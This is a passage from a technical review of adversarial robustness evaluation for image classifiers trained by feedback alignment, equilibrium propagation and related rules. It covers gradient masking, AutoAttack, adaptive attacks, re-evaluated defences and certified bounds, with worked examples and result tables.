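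*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) gives this worry some experimental support. It tested attacks on spiking networks trained by FA, DFA and a related rule, and found that attacks using the locally computed gradients can be ineffective because the feedback matrices are random. To avoid this problem, it computes the gradient on a surrogate model, with surrogate derivatives for the spikes.

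If Cheon and colleagues did use the transposed weights, their result would be the first evidence in this line of work that fixed feedback leads a network to weights that resist exact-gradient attacks. It would apply to small networks that classify about half of CIFAR-10 correctly. A trade-off with clean accuracy could hardly explain a gain at 0 degrees, where the network's clean accuracy is within 0.3 points of the backpropagation network's. Slower learning might explain a gain at larger angles. The main experiments trained every network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and a network that learns slowly may end with smaller weights and a smaller input gradient. Comparing it with a backpropagation network stopped at the same accuracy would test this.

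### Pretraining on noise

Two of the same researchers had earlier found another way to align the weights before training on real data. In *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) trained networks by FA on noise images with random labels. The labels had no relation to the images, but the forward weights still moved toward the feedback weights. After this pretraining, a two-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 53.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50.5 percent without the pretraining and 54.0 percent with backpropagation.

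"Robust" in the title refers to generalisation. The networks trained on MNIST and then classified shifted, rotated and rescaled digits, as well as handwritten digits from another dataset, USPS. The main text reports no adversarial attack. These networks could help test the 2025 claim, because pretraining improves the alignment without changing how the feedback works. If attacks through B succeeded more often after pretraining but attacks through the transposes did not, the apparent benefit of misalignment would be an artefact of the attack.

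### A network that learns by settling

Equilibrium propagation (EP), which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, trains networks whose neighbouring layers are connected in both directions by the same weights. The image stays fixed while the units repeatedly adjust to each other until their activity stops changing. This final state, the equilibrium, is the network's answer. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes how a small displacement of this equilibrium can carry the error signal, so the network needs no separate backward pass.

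A single unit with state s, input x and weight w is enough to illustrate this. The unit settles at s = wx, where the energy s²/2 − wxs is lowest. The training steps below use w = 0.5, x = 2 and a target of y = 2.

1. In the free phase, the unit settles at s = 1. Its cost, (s − y)²/2, is 0.5.
2. In the first nudged phase, a small multiple β of the cost is added to the energy. With β = 0.1 the unit settles a little closer to the target, at 1.091.
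3. In the second nudged phase, the same multiple is subtracted, and the unit settles farther away, at 0.889.
4. The weight then changes in proportion to

$$\frac{x\,(s^{\beta}-s^{-\beta})}{2\beta} = \frac{2\,(1.091-0.889)}{0.2} \approx 2.02$$

Ordinary gradient descent would use x(y − wx) = 2. The two values agree more closely as β shrinks, and *PotentialEP* (2026) describes EP in that limit as exact gradient descent on the cost. EP therefore approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute in the same network. It has no random matrix to distort the attacker's gradient. Its feedback connections, unlike those of FA, help determine the network's output and could in principle make it more robust.

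### Attacking through the settling steps

If F stands for one round of adjustment, the state develops as s(t+1) = F(s(t), x), with the same image x entering at every step. The image therefore affects the final state through every step. An attacker can unroll the process, treat each step as a layer and backpropagate through all of them. Close to equilibrium, differentiating through T steps gives

$$\frac{ds}{dx} \approx \left(I + F_s + F_s^2 + \dots + F_s^{T-1}\right)F_x \ \longrightarrow\ (I-F_s)^{-1}F_x$$

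where F_s and F_x are the derivatives of one step with respect to the state and the image. The sum converges if the effect of each step on later ones dies out. Stopping early leaves out the slower effects, and this can change the sign of a pixel's gradient. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the classification margin by 3 directly, and also raises it through a feedback loop by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, 10 in all. At equilibrium the pixel raises the margin by 7. An attacker who differentiates through three steps gets 2.71 − 3 = −0.29 and moves the pixel the wrong way. A fourth step is enough to correct the sign.

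In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) ran attacks of this kind on networks with four convolutional layers and a final readout layer. They used exact gradients and varied the number of settling steps in the attack from 10 to 70, which had a large effect on the results. With few steps, the attack was weaker and the network looked more robust. The results for 60 and 70 steps were the same within their uncertainty.

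They regard this as strong evidence against gradient masking, because the longer attacks would have been weaker if the gradient vanished as the network settled. This makes that kind of masking unlikely, but convergence only shows that the attacker has the settled network's exact gradient, which is useless if the network is saturated.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. A PGD attack with 20 iterations, the number Mansingh and colleagues used, needs 1,400 settling steps if each iteration runs for 70, and it has to backpropagate through all of them. The same attack on a feedforward network needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes. This makes it tempting to use fewer steps or a cruder gradient.

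EP itself suggests a cheaper method, because the attacker can treat the image as one more parameter. In the one-unit example, the two nudged states give an estimate for the derivative of the cost with respect to x of

$$-\frac{w\,(s^{\beta}-s^{-\beta})}{2\beta} \approx -0.505$$

while the exact value is −0.5. This takes two extra settling phases but no stored history, so it might even work on analog hardware that nobody can unroll. Mansingh and colleagues don't report trying it.

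### How much robustness the attacks left

The experiments compared the EP network with a similar convolutional network trained by backpropagation, the same convolutional network with adversarial training, and a vision transformer. In the table, a "length" limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes to the image. The other limits apply to each pixel.

| Attack and limit | Data | Backpropagation | EP | Adversarial training | Transformer |
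|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 88% | 88% | 74% | 85% |
| PGD, length 0.31 | CIFAR-10 | 31% | 63% | 76% | 48% |
| PGD, length 1.00 | CIFAR-10 | 11% | 15% | 52% | 19% |
| Square, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 13% | 47% | 55% | 15% |
| None | CIFAR-100 | 67% | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| AutoAttack, 3/255 | CIFAR-100 | 15% | 27% | 51% | 15% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 7% | 6% | 26% | 7% |
| Square, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 12% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

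The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate under a weak PGD attack than on clean CIFAR-10 images, which shouldn't happen on the same images, so differences of a few points mean little. The EP network's advantage at small perturbations is much larger than a few points.

The abstract describes the EP networks as about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This is roughly true under the Square attack on CIFAR-10, but not under strong gradient attacks. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the EP network on CIFAR-100 is no more robust to AutoAttack than the ordinary one.

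The table omits AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 because the printed results for EP are probably a mistake. At four perturbation sizes they are 86, 63, 44 and 15 percent, the same as under PGD. However, PGD limited the perturbation's overall length (L2 norm), while AutoAttack limited the change to each pixel. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, so AutoAttack's largest budget was well above PGD's. Two different attacks with different budgets are very unlikely to give the same four numbers, and someone may have copied the row.

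On CIFAR-100, where the rows differ, accuracy was 6 percent under AutoAttack and 24 percent under Square. Square is one of AutoAttack's four components, so the other three, which use gradients, must account for most of the damage. The gradients are evidently useful to an attacker. The CIFAR-10 results under Square are the best evidence that some of EP's robustness is real. With 600 test images, chance could shift each figure by about four points, but EP and backpropagation differ by 34 points. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found no such gain under Square for networks trained with feedback matrices.

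Results from another white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner, are harder to use. The attack sets no fixed limit on the perturbation. It minimises the perturbation's squared length plus a constant c times a penalty for leaving the label correct. At the largest c, the EP network kept 29 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, the highest of all the networks, although PGD with a length of only 1.00 had reduced it to 11 percent. The size of the network's logits may explain this. If the penalty depends on logit differences, dividing all the logits by ten has the same effect as dividing c by ten, so a network with small logits can look robust at a given c. Comparing networks at the same c isn't quite fair unless the software searched for a better c for each image.

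### Where the gain might come from

Mansingh and colleagues suggest that the settling process removes small disturbances. The equilibrium is an attractor, a state to which the network returns from anywhere nearby. But an attacker disturbs the image, not the network's state, and the image stays fixed while the network settles. Changing the image changes the energy function, so the network may settle into a different equilibrium. Mansingh and colleagues propose measuring how often a small perturbation changes the outcome, but leave this for future work. That measurement would describe typical perturbations better than worst-case ones.

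Researchers had similar hopes for deep equilibrium models, which use a numerical solver to find the state a layer would reach if applied repeatedly. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) found that ready-made attacks ran into masked gradients, because the solver's forward path and the gradient's backward path did not match. Attacks built from intermediate states of the forward pass overcame the masking, and the models turned out to be about as robust as ordinary deep networks. An EP evaluation could similarly combine gradients from several stages of settling, whereas Mansingh and colleagues attacked one stage at a time.

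The training rule is an unlikely source of the robustness, because it closely follows the exact gradient. The settling architecture is a more plausible source, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the backpropagation network both lacked feedback connections and used batch normalisation, which rescales the activity after each convolutional layer. Training the same settling network by backpropagation through its steps would show whether EP matters. The EP networks also did better than the others on every kind of ordinary image damage except changes in contrast, which is some evidence that the difference in robustness is real. Here, unlike in the work on initial alignment, the results with and without gradients agree.

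No independent group seems to have repeated the attacks. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) reports excellent robustness for a newer EP network, but it tests random noise in the weights and states, not attacks. *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models*, a follow-up by some of the original researchers, is more relevant. According to its title, feedforward networks distilled from EP networks, meaning trained to imitate their outputs, are equally robust. If so, settling isn't needed once the network has been trained, and anyone can check the claim with exact gradients, which take little compute. The size of the logits is worth checking first, since an earlier defence based on distillation owed its apparent robustness partly to logits that were a hundred times too large.

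## How to test a network trained without exact gradients

Existing attacks are enough to settle the open questions about feedback alignment, PEPITA and one-time alignment, and the networks are small. The procedure below mostly follows the guide by Carlini and colleagues, with additions for networks whose software may return something other than the exact gradient. Carlini and colleagues warn against following any such list mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could pass every item.

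1. State the threat model first: the perturbation limit, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows. A claim means little unless some experiment could contradict it. If a network is said to be robust only to examples generated with its own feedback matrices, an attack with a better gradient can't contradict the claim.
2. Attack through the exact gradient, whatever rule trained the network. Copy the forward weights into a standard implementation and confirm that both versions give the same outputs. Then move every pixel a tiny distance along the sign of the gradient and compare the actual change in the margin with the predicted one. In the worked example from the first section, a step of 0.001 should change the margin by 0.0078. If the software had returned a feedback signal of the same size at 80 degrees to the true gradient, the actual change would be about 0.0014. (Spiking networks and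 others with step functions always fail this check, so the tester has to try several surrogates instead.)
3. Count the zeros in the input gradient. If most entries are zero, attack the logit difference or rescale the logits, and repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic.
4. Vary the loss, step size, number of iterations and starting point. At 8/255, white-box attacks on photographs usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. Doubling the number of iterations should leave the success rate unchanged. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.
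5. Add attacks that don't use the network's own gradient. Query attacks such as Square read the class scores, which hardly change in a saturated network, so the tester should also run an attack that needs only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from a misclassified image and moves it along the decision boundary toward the original. For a transfer attack, the surrogate model should resemble the target as closely as possible.
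6. Raise ε until accuracy has to collapse, as in the grey-image test.
7. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it, and report the share of such images.
8. Publish the forward weights and the attack code. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined in 2018 as they spent attacking them.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they started from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of robust accuracy much below 50 percent.

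### AutoAttack

Testers often choose poor settings for PGD, so Croce and Hein built an attack with nothing to tune. AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four attacks in turn:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.
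- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square, with 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD explores the allowed range with large steps, then refines its best result with smaller ones. Its initial step size of 2ε is enough to move a pixel across the whole range. In a run of 100 iterations, it has checkpoints after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

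Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks on which a very large step size, 2ε, worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking. If an attack succeeds only with very large steps, the tester therefore has reason to suspect that the gradient is misleading.

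The second attack uses a version of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, the basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it would make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the target class's logit and also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

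Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other network, the two figures were within 0.03 points of each other. The next table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, by Mądry and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for the first four and 0.031, nearly the same, for the last.

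| Network | Accuracy reported by its designers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
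| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. For example, Pang and colleagues' network keeps 89.48 percent accuracy when the attack uses cross-entropy loss, but 0 percent when it uses a different loss.

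AutoAttack uses the gradients that the network's own code computes. If that code propagates errors backward through feedback matrices, three of the four attacks follow the wrong gradients, and only Square, which uses no gradients, tests the network properly.

The targeted attack is effective but slow, because it runs once for every target class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) get almost the same result from a single run in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the first gradient and the untargeted DLR loss after that. This may help because Auto-PGD's first step is so large that it sets the starting point for the rest of the search. Variant A+ adds a few steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class. The table gives the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks at 8/255 and the running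 time on one GPU.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| Untargeted DLR only | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 215 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

Using the losses in the opposite order made the attack weaker than the DLR loss alone.

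### Combining attacks image by image

A tester who runs two attacks has to record each attack's result on every image, because the two overall scores don't determine how many images survive both. Suppose that a network classifies 100 test images correctly and that each attack fools 40 of them, so both scores are 60 percent. If the attacks fool the same 40 images, 60 survive both. If the two sets don't overlap, only 20 survive. If the successes are independent, about 36 survive.

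More generally, for clean accuracy c and accuracies a₁ and a₂ under the two attacks, the joint accuracy a satisfies

$$\max(0,\ a_1+a_2-c)\ \le\ a\ \le\ \min(a_1,\ a_2)$$

If clean accuracy is 90 percent, the lower limit in the example rises from 20 to 30 percent, because the ten images that the network misclassifies without any attack count as errors under both attacks.

The joint accuracy is often close to the accuracy under the strongest single attack. For Wang and Zhang's network, accuracy is 31.19 percent under FAB alone and 29.35 percent under all four attacks together.

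Errors must be counted differently for networks with random components. If a tester runs such a network many times on each image, it will misclassify some images by chance alone. Croce and Hein therefore choose, for each image, the attack that does best on average over five runs.

### What a standard suite leaves out

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its best score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 66.56 percent in 2021 to 73.71 percent in spring 2026. The network that scored 73.71 percent had a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent and was trained with 300 million synthetic images.

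The leaderboard accepts only networks that AutoAttack can be expected to test reliably. They must generally have nonzero input gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop between the image and the output. Many of the networks in the preceding sections don't qualify. Spiking networks and the optical defence have step functions, Poisson encoding is random, and an equilibrium-propagation network minimises an energy to compute its output. A network trained by feedback alignment qualifies if the tester computes its gradient through the transposed weights.

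AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for networks that qualify. The defence by Xiao and colleagues in the table above is k-winners-take-all, one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, often reusing one that had defeated an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but no single technique worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

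K-winners-take-all replaces the ReLU. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless, because a small change to the image changes which outputs it keeps.

Take a layer with k = 1 and two units, whose values are 2.0 and 1.9. Only the first passes through. Let the classification margin be the first output minus the second, so that it is 2.0. Brightening a certain pixel raises the first unit by 1 and the second by 6 for each unit of brightness. The exact gradient of the margin is +1, because the second unit is switched off, so the attacker darkens the pixel. But brightening it by only 0.03 raises the units to 2.03 and 2.08. The second unit now wins, and the margin drops to −2.08. Darkening the pixel by 0.03 would give a margin of 1.97. The slope between these two points is

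$$\frac{-2.08-1.97}{0.06} = -67.5$$

which tells the attacker to brighten the pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, at least ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the margin around one image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a thousandth of the pixel range. They therefore estimated the slope from 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, which comes to two million evaluations per image. (They describe this as taking finite differences, but their printed formula averages gradients at the random points. In the example, that average would also have the right sign.)

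Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1 percent to zero for the plain network, and from 50.0 to 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack had reduced accuracy to 18.50 percent on a network with this defence, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40 percent by restarting Square 30 times. Because Square had been so much more effective than the gradient attacks, they added an automatic warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

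Another of the thirteen defences shows why an existing adaptive attack may not be enough. It detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the logits change. Its designers tested it with an attack that averaged gradients over the noise, the standard way to handle randomness, and claimed that it still detected 71.4 percent of attacks. That attack pushed the network toward unusually high confidence in the wrong class, which the detector noticed. Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, but made the logits of the attacked image match those of an ordinary image from another class. Their attack always fooled the classifier and was never detected.

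Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the tester designs after the defence is completely fixed, and compare it to evaluating a model on test data. Tristany Farinha and colleagues selected PEPITA networks for their accuracy under PGD, so by that standard these networks still need to be tested with a new attack.

### Recent re-evaluations

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". It feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and attaches a separate classifier to each of several layers. A function called CrossMax then adjusts the classifiers' logits so that no single layer or class dominates, and combines them by keeping the third-highest value for each class.

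Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and CrossMax both badly masked the defence's gradients. The defence had seemed promising because images built by following its gradients look to people like the target class, which also happens with some robust networks. Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the network that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they improved the attack.

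| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The final CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 100 images, so it is uncertain by about six points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point drop.

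Zhang and colleagues also checked the original attack with a test by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every image has an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the attack. If the attack doesn't find one, the attack is flawed. The original attack succeeded on only 60 percent of the images. The same test would suit feedback alignment, because an attack through an idle feedback matrix should fail it on almost every image.

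An attack can contain mistakes too. In an earlier version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the end of the previous stage, so the total perturbation could be ten times too large. Fort found the error, and in the corrected evaluation one program saves the attacked images and a separate program tests them on the original defence.

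A smaller correction changed the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to remove small variations of its internal features around their average. Adding it to the network that now ranks first appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 percent, but accuracy fell to 73.10 percent when the attack used BPDA. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100. The original network has 42.67 percent, and the version with MeanSparse has 44.78 percent under AutoAttack and 42.25 percent with BPDA. The whole apparent gain disappeared in both cases, and neither had triggered the warning about Square.

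Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested what appears to be the same CIFAR-100 network, and none of their combinations of attacks reduced its accuracy below 44.3 percent. Their improvements change the attack's loss and starting point, so they could not correct for an operation that corrupts the gradient during the backward pass.

Better attacks made a larger difference in the 2025 tests of spiking networks and ballot classifiers, where the computed gradient was often zero.

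### When the attacker has less than full access

A restricted attacker is the right model when a defender wants to protect a particular system and can realistically keep some information about it from attackers. Examples are the optical defence and a classifier that a company runs on its own servers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine recent defences against adaptive attackers without white-box access, and examines how the defences' robustness changes as those attackers get stronger.

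Carlini and colleagues list two other reasons for measuring robustness: to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to compare machines with people. Keeping information from the attacker serves neither purpose, because it changes which adversarial examples the attacker can find but not which ones exist. A claim that a training rule makes networks robust is also about the networks themselves, so testing it requires an attack with full access.

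Hiding the feedback matrices of a network trained by feedback alignment does not protect it, because an attacker doesn't need them. If the forward weights are also secret, the attacker faces the same problem as with any other network whose weights are secret.

For a defence with a real secret, the most useful report includes two accuracy scores for the same network, images and ε, one against attackers who know the secret and one against attackers who don't. It should also include what the attackers without the secret had, such as training data, queries per image or time on the hardware, and how long recovering the secret would take. For example, if an optical network kept 40 percent accuracy against attackers without its matrix and 5 percent against attackers with it, the secret would account for 35 percentage points. If recovering the matrix took a minute, a reader would rely on the 5 percent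 score.

An attack that uses secret information doesn't refute a claim of robustness only against attackers who lack it. Carlini and colleagues ask critics to keep to a defence's stated threat model, but see no justification for assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence exists.

### What certified bounds add

A certified bound, unlike a score under attack, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. It comes from a proof that the network classifies a given share of the test images correctly under every perturbation within ε. The proof uses only the forward computation, so a feedback matrix or a vanishing gradient can't inflate the bound.

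The simplest method replaces each pixel by the range of values it may take and carries the ranges through the network. If the lowest possible margin is still above zero, the image is certified. But the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose that a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that two hidden units both copy it, and that the margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1. Treating the two ranges separately gives

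$$0.4-0.6+0.1=-0.1 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.6-0.4+0.1=0.3$$

so the method fails to certify an image that is perfectly safe. Computing the exact answer is not a practical alternative for large networks, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

The bounds are most useful for networks trained to make them tight. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network of this kind at ε = 0.3. Its designers had reported 96.38 percent accuracy under attack and proved a lower bound of 93.32 percent. AutoAttack lowered the upper bound to 93.96 percent. A stronger attack could therefore reduce the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images.

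For a network not trained for certification, such as an ordinary feedback-alignment network, the lower bound may well be close to zero at the same ε. This would not show that the network is fragile, although a high bound would show that it is robust at that ε. Randomised smoothing instead averages the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It needs only the network's outputs, so it could also be used with spiking or optical networks, but the guarantee covers the averaged classifier, not the original one.
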